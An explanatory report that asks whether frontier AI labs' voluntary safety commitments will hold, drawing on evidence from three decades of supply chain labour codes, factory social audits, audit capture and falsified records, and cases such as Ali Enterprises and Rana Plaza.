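# Do voluntary safety commitments by AI labs hold? Evidence from supply chain labour codes

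## What are supply chain codes, and what have AI labs promised?

A supply chain code of conduct is a company's written standard for labour conditions at its suppliers. Clothing and footwear companies began to write such codes in the early 1990s, after journalists and campaigners found children, forced labourers and underpaid workers making their products. The company that sets the code and sells the finished goods is the brand, or buyer, and the factory or farm that must follow the code is the supplier. Governments did not require the early codes and left the brands to enforce them. Scholars call this private regulation, meaning that companies or other non-state bodies set and enforce the rules.

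Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier labs, have made similar promises. They have said they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these promises also began as voluntary. Labour codes have a record of more than thirty years, much of it measured in factory audits, while the AI promises have a record of a little over three. Whether the record of labour codes can help predict how well the AI promises will hold depends on how alike the two kinds of promise are.

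### Why brands wrote codes

Nike is an example of how the problem arose. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) recounts that the company designed and sold shoes but had closed its American factories by the early 1980s. In 1982 factories in Korea and Taiwan made 86 per cent of its athletic footwear. When costs rose there, Nike urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. By the mid-2000s its products came from more than 800 factories with over 600,000 workers in 51 countries, while Nike itself employed 24,291 people.

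Many governments in these countries had little capacity to enforce their labour laws, and by then most were reluctant to press foreign companies. Jenkins (2001), in *Codes of Conduct*, a study for the United Nations Research Institute for Social Development, traces the change. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, some 22 developing countries passed laws to control multinationals, and a UN centre set up in 1974 drafted an international code for these companies. In the 1980s the same governments began competing for foreign investment, and UN members never agreed on the draft. Of the 145 changes that countries made to their foreign investment rules in 1998, 136 favoured investors.

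Nike's managers at first refused responsibility, arguing that the workers were not Nike employees. That position was hard to sustain because, as Jenkins argues, when a buyer already dictates its suppliers' designs, quality and delivery dates, it is a short step to holding the buyer responsible for how those suppliers treat their workers. Brands were also vulnerable to bad publicity because much of their value lay in their reputation. Bob Haas, the chief executive of Levi Strauss, said in 1994 that "a TV expose on working conditions can undo years of effort".

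Several codes followed exposés of this sort. The American Prospect's *Starbucks Solution* (2001) lists some of them: Wal-Mart adopted a code after NBC filmed children working for its garment suppliers in Bangladesh, and Toys "R" Us adopted one after a "toycott" of Chinese products. After reports that its contractors in Saipan had held Chinese women in near-slavery, Levi Strauss promised to use only contractors who paid fairly. Nike had a code by 1992, but the scandals continued, and in 1998 its founder, Phil Knight, lamented that its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

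Companies probably adopted codes mainly to protect their brands, but some also hoped to head off regulation. The United States Council for International Business, which opposed legally binding standards, argued that self-regulation might reduce the pressure for new rules. A market leader could also gain from a standard that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet. Jenkins finds that the timing and content of codes closely followed outside pressure: companies wrote codes on bribery after the American investigations of the 1970s, on the environment after the Bhopal disaster, and on labour after the revelations about child workers. As a result, codes were concentrated in branded consumer goods and focused on the abuses that shocked customers in rich countries.

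### From one company's code to an industry of them

Levi Strauss' *Code of Conduct* dates the company's guidelines to 1991 and calls them the first comprehensive guidelines from a multinational (Jenkins puts their adoption in 1992). A Levi Strauss executive recalled in Reuters Events' *The jeans icon Levi Strauss is also a pioneer* that competitors laughed because they expected the code to be costly and to disqualify many suppliers. Nike followed in 1992, Gap and Reebok also adopted codes, and by the mid-1990s European retailers such as C&A were doing the same.

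Companies then began to write codes jointly with outside groups. In 1995 investigators found more than 70 people working in slavery behind barbed wire at a garment factory in El Monte, California, and a year later news broke that child labour was used to make a clothing line owned by the television host Kathie Lee Gifford. President Clinton responded by bringing companies, unions and human rights groups together in August 1996, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fair Labor*. The group wrote a workplace code and principles for monitoring it, and in 1999 it set up the Fair Labor Association to oversee both.

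Social Accountability International, founded in 1997, owns SA8000, a standard to which factories can seek certification. The *SA8000® Standard* explains that accredited auditing firms inspect the factories, rather than Social Accountability International itself. In Britain, retailers, charities and trade unions founded the Ethical Trading Initiative in 1998 with government start-up grants, and negotiated a model code called the Base Code. The Fair Labor Association and the Ethical Trading Initiative are multi-stakeholder initiatives, meaning that companies run them jointly with campaign groups, unions or both.

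A World Bank study estimated that there were over 1,000 corporate codes by 2003, and they are now common. In *Navigating corporate responsibility in global supply chains using codes of conduct*, Vandenbroucke (2025) looked for supplier codes at 1,241 of the world's largest listed companies and collected 880. Nearly 90 per cent of the European companies had one, compared with about 70 per cent of the American companies and 34 per cent of those in the Asian sample. A standard list of labour rights appears in up to 90 per cent of the codes, regardless of region or sector.

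### One rule through the audit cycle

The limit on working hours in Nike's code is a simple example of what a code does in a factory. Under the March 2005 version, which Locke and colleagues reprint, a contractor may regularly require no more than 60 hours of work a week, or fewer if local law sets a lower limit, and must regularly give one day off in seven.

Companies bind suppliers to their codes by contract. An early version of Nike's code bound business partners through a signed memorandum of understanding, and suppliers also have to post the code in the factory. New factories must first pass an approval process, and 57 per cent of candidates passed in 2004.

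An inspection against a code is called a social audit. Commercial firms carry out the audits in most supply chains, but by the time of the study Nike had taken its main audit in-house after several scandals over outside auditors. Its compliance specialists carried out this audit, which was announced in advance, took 48 hours spread over several days, covered more than 80 items and gave a score out of 100. Nike's production staff also made a general check once or twice a year, which took about a day. Each year the Fair Labor Association sent monitors, unannounced, to 5 per cent of Nike's suppliers.

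If the auditors find people working 65 hours a week, the factory's grade falls to C on a scale from A to D, and the problem goes on its Master Action Plan, a list of faults with dates for fixing them. If a tenth of the workforce works more than 72 hours, the grade is D, as it is for forced labour or falsified records. A factory with more than 30 per cent of its plan overdue gets a C even if every item is minor, and above 40 per cent it gets a D. Nike's local compliance manager sets the grade from all the audits and visits, so a later inspection can raise it.

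The last step is the loss of orders, where the rules are vaguer. Nike passed the grades to the managers who placed its orders, to inform their decisions, but no grade in the published scheme automatically led to a cut. Levi Strauss had firmer written rules. It could withdraw production at once or demand a corrective plan with a deadline, and it would end the relationship if the contractor failed to meet the plan. Yet the company also said its goal was to achieve change in partnership with contractors, not to punish them. In both cases the buyer alone decided whether to cut orders, and doing so meant finding another factory.

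### What the AI labs promised

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments at the White House. The fact sheet, White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets them out. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information on managing risks with each other, governments and researchers;
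- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- research societal risks such as discrimination;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Of the steps in Nike's cycle, these commitments include a written standard and the beginnings of an audit. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not explained how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A lab could find a dangerous ability, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Ee and O'Brien also wondered whether the commitments would help lead to regulation or hinder it, a question long asked about labour codes. The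 Biden administration said it would also pursue legislation.

Sixteen organisations signed a further-reaching set of commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). The signatories included all seven of the White House companies and newcomers such as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, to check how close its models came to that level, and to set out what it would do if a model reached it. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. Of the AI promises, this comes closest to the loss of orders under supply chain codes. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided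 they gave their reasons in public.

They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, a deadline that some of them missed. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic had released one in September 2023, months before Seoul. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy has changed a good deal since. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has sections on regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, and commitments that relate to competitors. Google, which owns the lab Google DeepMind, and xAI both signed at Seoul, so they also agreed to set thresholds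 and publish a framework.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It later applied the same principle when its Astra model neared Critical in cyberattacks.

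Much of the commitment's effect depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. For cyberattacks, whether a model counts as High depends on whether it can automate the work. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this is vague, and that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates what they do. OpenAI also judges for itself whether risk has been "sufficiently minimized", whereas an auditor can check a factory's numerical limit on working hours against time records, if the records are honest.

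Laws now cover some of what the labs have promised. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Labs have also continued to make voluntary promises, most recently in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

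### Who writes, who follows, who judges

| Promise | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brand's own code | The brand | Its suppliers | The brand's staff, or auditing firms |
| A multi-stakeholder code | Companies with campaign groups, unions or both | Member companies and their suppliers | Varies: outside monitors, or members' own annual reports |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | The seven companies | Nobody named; the companies report in public |
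| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Two governments and the signatories | The sixteen signatories | Each signatory, with whatever outside help it chooses |
| A lab's safety framework | The lab | The lab | Mainly the lab, with some outside review |

Under a brand's code, the buyer sets the standard and monitors compliance, while the supplier has to comply and often pays the cost. Vandenbroucke criticises this imbalance in *The Evolution of Codes of Conduct to Ensure Labor Rights*, but it does give the buyer leverage over the supplier. A frontier lab writes rules for itself. It has far more direct control over its own models than Nike had over a factory in Vietnam, but if it breaks its rules, it must impose the penalty on itself.

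Outsiders have a limited part in judging whether AI labs keep to their safety frameworks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The Seoul signatories agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in this assessment, so a signatory could meet the commitment by stating that none of them do. Assessment under the early labour codes was not very independent either. *Levi Strauss & Co. Terms of Engagement Audits* (Baron, 1994) reports that the company wrote a standard audit form and then left the audits to its own sourcing organisations.

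### Three meanings of "hold"

A promise can hold in three senses, and it may hold in one but not another. The text can stay in force, the company can do what it promised, and the harm the promise was meant to prevent can become rarer.

It is easiest to check whether a text stays in force. The Ethical Trading Initiative reports that its Base Code is almost the same today as in 1998. Anthropic's policy has gone through many versions in three years, and anyone who wants to know which of the 2023 promises survive has to compare those versions. Stability alone proves little, since a company that never acts on its code can leave it unchanged for decades.

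Vandenbroucke uses the term "symbolic adoption" for when a company adopts a code but does not change its behaviour, put the code into its contracts or even raise it with suppliers. An AI lab that signed at Seoul and then published no framework would be a clear example. "Symbolic implementation" is harder to spot, because the company sets up audits and procedures, but they cannot achieve the code's purpose. Organisation scholars call either one decoupling if it lasts. Suppliers gave Locke and colleagues a small example. They worked for several brands, each with its own detailed guide, and moved their fire extinguishers around to suit whichever brand's auditor was due. Each brand could then record that its rule was being followed, although the moves made nobody safer from fire.

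Obeying a rule can even do harm. When inspectors for Levi Strauss found underage girls working for two contractors in Bangladesh, the contractors could have complied with the ban on child labour by dismissing them, but Levi Strauss said this would have exposed the girls to exploitation and hardship. Instead, the contractors kept paying the girls while they attended school and promised them jobs afterwards, and Levi Strauss paid for tuition, books and uniforms. An audit form that recorded only whether children were working in the factory would have shown the same result for dismissal and schooling.

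For an AI lab, the equivalent failure would be to run every test in its framework and apply every safeguard it had promised, but still release a model that helps someone do serious damage because the tests did not detect that it could.

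## Did labour codes improve conditions in factories?

Nike's audits are the longest early record of what happened after a brand began to enforce its code. Locke and colleagues studied the audits of more than 800 suppliers from 1998 to 2005. Almost 80 per cent of the suppliers they could follow over time stayed at the same level or got worse. Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone had achieved little, and that factories did better where Nike also helped them schedule work and raise quality.

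Richard Locke's later book, *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), added other companies, including Hewlett-Packard, and drew on visits to more than 120 factories and some 700 interviews in 14 countries. Locke found that codes had brought basic improvements in areas such as health and safety, but had done much less to reduce excessive hours or protect the freedom to form unions. Many factories also moved in and out of compliance from one audit to the next.

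We cannot tell from either result how the same factories would have fared without a code. Nike monitored its whole supply chain, so there was no unmonitored group to compare with, and a factory that stayed the same might have got worse without monitoring. The scores also depend on what auditors notice and record. Auditors will find more faults in an unchanged factory once they learn where to look, and managers can hide faults if they know what the auditors check.

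Random assignment would deal with the first problem, but few researchers have managed it. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* describes one trial, in which 41 garment factories were assigned to six months of intensive monitoring of their safety committees and another 43 had to wait about 11 months for it.

*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017), a later study of Nike, did have a comparison group, though not a random one. It followed more than 300 clothing factories in 11 developing countries while Nike encouraged them to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to cut waste and delay. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in factories that adopted the system with the change over the same period in those that had not, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in noncompliance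 with standards that mostly concern wages and working hours, but it had no measurable effect on health and safety. The gain came from changing how factories ran production, which fits Locke's view that inspection alone does not remove the causes of long hours.

### Safer workplaces, but no new unions

An overall audit grade combines rules, some much harder to meet than others. In 2003 the Ethical Trading Initiative commissioned a study of what each rule in its Base Code had changed for workers. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) reports that by then 29 member companies had over 20,000 suppliers under their codes and had assessed around 9,000 of them.

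The Institute of Development Studies' *Report on the ETI Impact Assessment 2006* (2006) covers 25 worksites: garment and footwear factories in India and Vietnam, fruit producers in South Africa, banana farms in Costa Rica and horticultural firms in Britain. Researchers asked managers and workers what had changed since the code was introduced, what had caused each change, and whether it was for the better. They interviewed 418 workers, some of them at home. The table gives the main counts.

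| Change due at least partly to codes | Worksites, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Better health and safety | 20 |
| Shorter regular or overtime hours | 16 |
| Payment of the minimum wage to certain workers | 9 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| Some help to union activity or the freedom to organise | 5 |
| More union members or a new collective agreement | 0 |

Labour codes did far more for what researchers call outcome standards than for process rights. Outcome standards cover visible conditions such as fire exits and protective equipment, while process rights, such as the right to form a union, give workers the power to act for themselves. A factory can install a fire exit once and show it to every buyer, but a union can ask for higher pay every year. Many of the Indian employers in the study appeared hostile to unions even though they formally allowed them. Vietnam did not permit independent unions,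 so no supplier there could fully meet the code's provisions on union rights.

The five sites where codes helped a little were in Vietnam and Costa Rica. In Vietnam, union representatives at two factories said buyers' interest had made them more active. The Costa Rican farms belonged to a company that had signed an agreement with international and regional union federations after a long campaign by unions and charities. Almost all the workers there said managers now told them they were free to join a union. But some workers still thought they could lose their jobs if they joined, and some supervisors still warned against it.

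The improvements also had drawbacks. Workers with young children tended to welcome shorter hours, but many migrants without children wanted the overtime pay. All three Costa Rican farms and two Vietnamese factories stopped hiring 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the code allows to work under restrictions, because excluding them was easier than applying the restrictions. Some families lost income they needed, and some of the young people had neither a school place nor another job.

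Permanent workers gained the most from labour codes. Contract workers, who are recruited and often paid by an outside labour supplier, gained little and sometimes lost. Institute of Development Studies researchers heard that some factories kept regular staff within the overtime limit by bringing in more contract workers, although they could not verify how common this was. One South African farm had passed an outside audit with only minor safety faults, but its contract workers had no written contracts and suffered verbal abuse from the contractor.

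The sample probably makes the codes look more effective than they were. Several suppliers refused to take part and some companies were slow to list their suppliers, so better-run sites were more likely to be studied. It is also uncertain what caused the changes, because the evidence relies on people's memories and few suppliers knew which of their buyers belonged to the Ethical Trading Initiative. In South Africa and Britain, legislation and other industry codes had already brought the major safety improvements, and labour codes added minor ones. Because these biases would tend to exaggerate what the codes achieved, the finding that there were no new unions or collective agreements is more convincing.

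### Long relationships and good audit scores

If buyers' pressure improves conditions, it should work best on suppliers that depend most on one buyer. In the 2006 assessment of British, Indian and other suppliers, buyers seemed to have more influence when they took a larger share of a site's output, ordered regularly and stayed for years, though the researchers thought their sample was too small for a definite conclusion.

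*Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical and interview data from a global clothing supplier and a global retailer of home products. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the paper, the Chinese factories with higher audit scores did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions. Neither did those that sold a larger share of their output to the buyer or had supplied it for longer. Foreign-owned factories, larger ones and those in more remote places had fewer violations. Men, older workers and those who had been in the job longer also fared better.

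The evidence covers only two companies' suppliers in one country, so it cannot establish how buyers' influence works everywhere. But the finding on audit scores is a problem for any brand, because brands use those scores to decide which suppliers to trust.

Kuruvilla and colleagues see this as a case of decoupling, in which brands inspected factories and the factories took part, but conditions did not improve as a result. They argue that this happens because the field is opaque, meaning that it is hard to see what factories do and to work out which practices lead to better conditions. A brand can therefore keep adding audits and training without learning that they are not working.

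The 2006 assessment has examples of both difficulties. In India, contract workers said that managers emptied the medical boxes when no buyer or auditor was around, and at two Vietnamese sites protective glasses were brought out only for visits. Each Indian supplier faced up to 30 different codes, as well as labour law and pressure from campaigners. If working hours fell in such a factory, neither the manager nor the buyers could be sure whose demand had caused the change. Some failures, though, had causes that were clear to the suppliers, who complained about them to the researchers.

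### How orders push factories to break the code

Suppliers in all five case studies said that their buyers' purchasing practices made it harder to treat workers well. They most often mentioned the limit on working hours, which they struggled to stay within when buyers set short, inflexible deadlines.

Suppose a factory has planned six ten-hour days to finish an order of jackets, which brings its machinists to the code's 60-hour weekly limit. The buyer then changes the colour but keeps the delivery date. The factory cannot recruit and train new machinists within a few days. It can make its staff work beyond the limit, pass some of the work to a workshop that the buyer has not approved and the auditor will not see, or keep to the code by delivering late and risk losing the next order.

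British horticulture shows how this can arise without anyone intending it. An operations manager recalled that until 1997 or 1998, retailers employed planners who placed orders a week at a time. Store managers then took over, and because their employers judged them on waste, they ordered cautiously at first and raised their orders as the weekend approached. Managers at almost all the worksites came to set working hours day by day, and temporary workers were a convenient way to cope. In India, two of the six factories lengthened hours because lead times had shortened, which conflicted directly with the codes they had agreed to follow.

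Low prices did similar damage to wages. Buyers demanded higher quality while prices fell, and a few large supermarkets could dictate terms to many growers. A South African fruit supplier told Barrientos and Smith that pressure on prices meant "wages can't be increased". Suppliers have an interest in blaming their customers, and the results from lean manufacturing suggest that some overtime comes from poor planning inside the factory. Even so, suppliers of bananas, fruit, vegetables, shoes and clothes made very similar complaints, and the account from British horticulture included a specific change and its date.

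*Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) tests whether a brand gives more orders to factories that improve. It matches audit records from a North American sportswear company, which it calls Active, with every order the company placed from 2012 to 2015. Active had about 70 supplier factories and a good reputation on labour standards. Its staff logged 1,940 violations and considered two-thirds of them corrected. The average number of open violations per factory fell from about seven to between five and six.

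Factories that improved did not receive more orders, and if anything, orders grew at those that got worse. One large clothing supplier had 13 open violations in 2012, almost double the average. After two years of advice from Active's staff, it had fixed every violation from its latest audit, but its orders stayed about the same from year to year.

Active dropped some factories with poor records, but it used no commercial rewards or penalties between friendly advice and expulsion, a gap that Amengual and colleagues call the "missing middle". The gap arose because Active had built stable relationships with its suppliers, which made it hard to move orders in response to an audit, and not because bad factories were cheaper. Campaigners often ask brands, with good reason, to commit to suppliers for longer, but this can also make it harder for a brand to enforce its code.

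Active is one mid-sized company, and other evidence differs. An earlier study by Distelhorst and Locke found that exporters in 36 countries received more orders on average when their compliance improved. Amengual and colleagues, who discuss that study, also mention Indonesian factories that allowed unions to form, failed to keep their foreign customers, and closed.

### Higher wages under public pressure

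A factory that ignores a code saves money if nobody catches it. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, borrow a model of minimum wage compliance to describe the choice. Let *w* be the wage the factory would otherwise pay, *M* the required wage, and π the profit it makes at each. If an inspector catches the factory, it must pay both the required wage and a penalty, *F*. With a probability μ of being caught, breaking the rule pays when

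(1 − μ) × [π(w) − π(M)] > μF

For example, if paying the required wage would cut a factory's profit by 100,000 dollars and the chance of being caught is one in five, the penalty *F* has to exceed 400,000 dollars before complying is more profitable than cheating. *F* stays low when a code leads to audits but factories seldom lose orders. A campaign against a famous brand can raise both the chance of exposure and the losses that follow.

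The best evidence that such pressure can work comes from Indonesia in the 1990s. The United States threatened to withdraw tariff privileges over workers' rights, and the Indonesian government responded by doubling the minimum wage in real terms. At the same time, activists campaigned against Nike and other companies that bought textiles, shoes and clothing from Indonesian factories. Because the minimum wage applied to all manufacturers while the campaigns concentrated on three industries, Harrison and Scorse could use a difference-in-differences design to separate the effects of the campaigns from those of the minimum wage.

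The higher minimum wage raised the real pay of unskilled workers by an estimated 25 per cent between 1990 and 1996. In foreign-owned and exporting plants in the three target industries, pay rose by a further 10 to 20 per cent compared with similar plants in other industries. In total, real wages at targeted plants rose by as much as half. This gain was much larger than any the 2006 assessment found for any group of workers, and it was in pay, which codes rarely improved.

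The owners bore part of the cost. In the published version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that profits and investment fell and that smaller plants became more likely to close. They found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment, because surviving plants had hired enough workers to make up for the closures. The minimum wage, by contrast, cut unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. In *Improving the conditions of workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) note that demand for Indonesian textiles, shoes and clothes was growing, which may be one reason the campaigns did not have the same effect. The same wage rise might have reduced employment in a shrinking market.

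Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the finding on jobs, arguing that the earlier work ignored differences between the targeted firms and the comparison group. To correct for this, Makioka used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other firms whose employment had followed the same path before the campaigns began. Mahmood and Powell (2024), in *No Sweat?*, report that with this method, Makioka found that employment at targeted firms fell by 29.8 per cent.

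The two estimates measure slightly different things. Harrison and Scorse removed the effect of the minimum wage before estimating the campaigns' effect, while Makioka's figure includes jobs lost because campaigns made firms obey the minimum wage law. This explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all. If the comparison group was a poor match for jobs, it may also have been a poor match for wages, so the size of the pay rise is less certain than it appears.

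The Indonesian studies also did not isolate the effect of codes. Nike and others signed codes in response to the campaigns, but the estimates cover everything that companies did under pressure, including direct wage increases. Research from Costa Rica comes closer to testing the rules themselves. Mahmood and Powell, who work at a free-market institute and are sceptical of anti-sweatshop activism, cite a 2022 study of multinationals that imposed standards on pay and conditions on their suppliers. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found that employment at the suppliers fell substantially, and estimated with an economic model that some low-paid workers gained but most lost. Codes that buyers enforce can therefore change more than the codes in Nike's early records did, but some workers may lose their jobs or never get one as a result.

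## Why do paid auditors miss violations?

Brands rely on audits to find out which suppliers break their codes, but auditors miss many violations. One reason is that factories hide them. Another is audit capture, where an auditor's findings skew towards the interests of whoever chooses or pays the auditor.

### How auditors come to depend on their clients

Suppose a retailer requires a toy factory to have a social audit before its first order, and the factory's manager asks three auditing firms for a price. All three know that the manager wants a clean report, and that a firm known for reporting many faults will probably lose the job. The winner charges between 500 and 1,500 dollars a day, the range given in *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017), and hopes to be hired again next year. It can keep the client without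 lying by sending one auditor instead of two, accepting the payroll sheets without checking them, and leaving out a blocked fire exit that the manager clears while the auditor watches.

Often the buyer pays the auditor instead, which gives the factory less influence over the auditor. But buyers have mixed motives. They want to be warned of a scandal, but once they have a written report of forced overtime, they must either act on it, perhaps by moving a large order, or risk having to explain later why they did nothing. If auditors bring only bad news, "why would the company continue to pay them?" asked Sarah Newell, who works for a network that promotes worker-led monitoring, in the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*.

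The client also decides what the auditor looks at. LeBaron and colleagues surveyed 31 suppliers at a trade fair in Guangzhou in 2012 and interviewed 38 auditors and corporate clients in North America and London. One auditor told them, "We will audit as far down as the brand wants to go". Many retailers audit only the firms they buy from directly, and most audits leave out labour agencies and contractors. In the coffee trade, for example, a retail manager said that auditors check that a cooperative pays its farmers, but nobody checks that the farmers pay their pickers. Brands said their direct suppliers were responsible for auditing subcontractors, but many suppliers at the fair said they did not audit them. Auditors are therefore least likely to meet contract workers, who also gained least from the codes in the 2006 study of the Base Code.

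Auditors fail to record some abuses even in the factories they visit. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* cites an analysis of audit reports on Sedex, a platform where companies share them. Over three years, auditors recorded 235,000 problems, but only 935 of them (0.4 per cent) specifically concerned gender. Many supply chain factories employ mainly women, so the figure probably reflects what auditors looked for more than what happened there.

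An auditor who does suspect a violation has few powers. A government inspector can usually impose fines and start a prosecution, but a private auditor cannot make a manager unlock a door or a drawer, and cannot protect a worker from being sacked for speaking up.

The finished audit report normally goes to the client and stays confidential, so the workers it describes cannot correct it. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights, alleges that the auditing firm Intertek wrote up one audit of a supplier, V.K. Garment, in three different ways. The dispute was before the British courts when the group published this allegation. Outsiders could compare the audit documents only because litigation in Thailand and Britain had made them public.

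A brand can avoid some of these problems by employing its own auditors, as Nike did. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global clothing brand and found that in-house auditors recorded more violations. But in-house auditors still work for a company that may not want to hear about violations, and they still depend on what the factory shows them.

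### How factories prepare for an audit

Factories usually know roughly when the auditor will come, which gives them time "to drill their people on what they need to say", as one of LeBaron and colleagues' informants put it. Managers can also keep two sets of books. The real payroll might show 75-hour weeks, while the auditor's copy shows 58 hours with overtime paid at the legal rate. The factory keeps a set of time cards to match the false payroll, so an auditor who compares the two will find no discrepancy.

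Suppliers can send work that would break the code to a "shadow factory", a workshop the buyer does not know about. China Labor Watch, a campaign group based in New York, obtained instructions from a Walmart packaging supplier on how to conceal a shadow factory, how to adjust safety records and how workers should lie about their wages and hours. Walmart's auditors had raised no concerns about the plant. Some suppliers now hire former auditors to advise them on how to pass audits.

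Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) reports that at most of the worksites in its recent investigations, workers described employers or recruiters covering up possible abuses. In India, Malaysia and Myanmar, the organisation found managers falsifying documents, coaching workers to lie and hiding workers they appeared to employ unlawfully. Workers often have reasons to go along with this, because if the factory fails an audit, it could lose its orders and they could lose their jobs.

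Sarosh Kuruvilla and a team at Cornell University produced the best-known estimate of how often auditors receive bad information. An unnamed leading auditing company gave them the results of audits from 2011 to 2017. According to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, about 45 per cent of the 40,458 audits relied on falsified or unreliable information. More than half of the 31,652 audits in China and India did. The Toronto Star puts the share at 41 per cent for clothing factories alone.

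Almost four-fifths of these audits were in China and India, so 45 per cent is not a world average. The share in the other countries, calculated from the published numbers, was below about 30 per cent. "Unreliable" also covers more than falsification, and all the audits came from one company. The direction of the errors matters more than the exact share. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. One would expect this pattern if managers had altered the records to pass, whereas careless record-keeping would produce errors in both directions.

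The estimate also limits how much of the failure we can blame on capture, because even an honest auditor with no fear of losing the client could be fooled by a false payroll.

### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

In 2012 auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, met Social Accountability International's SA8000 standard. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, note that locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them, which clearly violated the standard.

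Auditors needed no special expertise to see these faults. A manager can unlock a door for the day of an audit, but bars on a window are harder to hide, so deception by the factory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The way certification works may also contribute, because factories that want a certificate sometimes commission and pay for the audit themselves. A factory can show a certificate to every customer, so the certificate is worth more to it than a single buyer's audit and gives it a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

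Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories under a monitoring scheme run by amfori BSCI, a business association. According to the trade publication ASI (2019), the auditors reportedly said the building was of "good construction quality" and failed to identify child labour.

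Structural engineering fell outside a social audit of this kind. The large auditing firm whose records Short and colleagues analysed had a standard health and safety checklist with items on emergency preparedness, fire safety, toilets and the work floor, but no category for whether the building was sound. Social auditors are not engineers, and nobody should expect them to calculate what load a column can bear. But then they should not have commented on the construction at all, because a brand reading the report would have had no reason to send an engineer. The limited scope does not excuse missing child labour, which practically every code prohibits.

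Some brands did not know that their clothes came from Rana Plaza. A company manager told LeBaron and colleagues that brands were surprised to find their products there and immediately responded that a supplier had subcontracted the work in breach of contract. No audit of their approved factories would have warned them about the building. Brands and unions responded to the building's collapse with the Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement on factory safety.

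### Who is on the audit team

If the auditor's circumstances matter, different auditors should report different things about the same factory. Short and colleagues tested this using 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest social auditing firms conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so a team could not look strict merely because it had visited worse factories. They also controlled for factors such as team size, the number of previous audits, and whether the visit was announced. The firm said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent its strictest auditors where it expected more violations.

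The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table gives the estimated difference that each factor made.

| Factor | Violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all female, not all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, not all male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | 0.14 more |
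| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. The firm's own courses, on subjects such as spotting payroll manipulation, made a detectable difference, but a postgraduate degree did not. All-male teams recorded the fewest violations. Social auditors told Short and colleagues that factories tend to have mainly female workers and male managers, and that the women talk more openly to female auditors. This may explain the result, but the data cannot confirm it.

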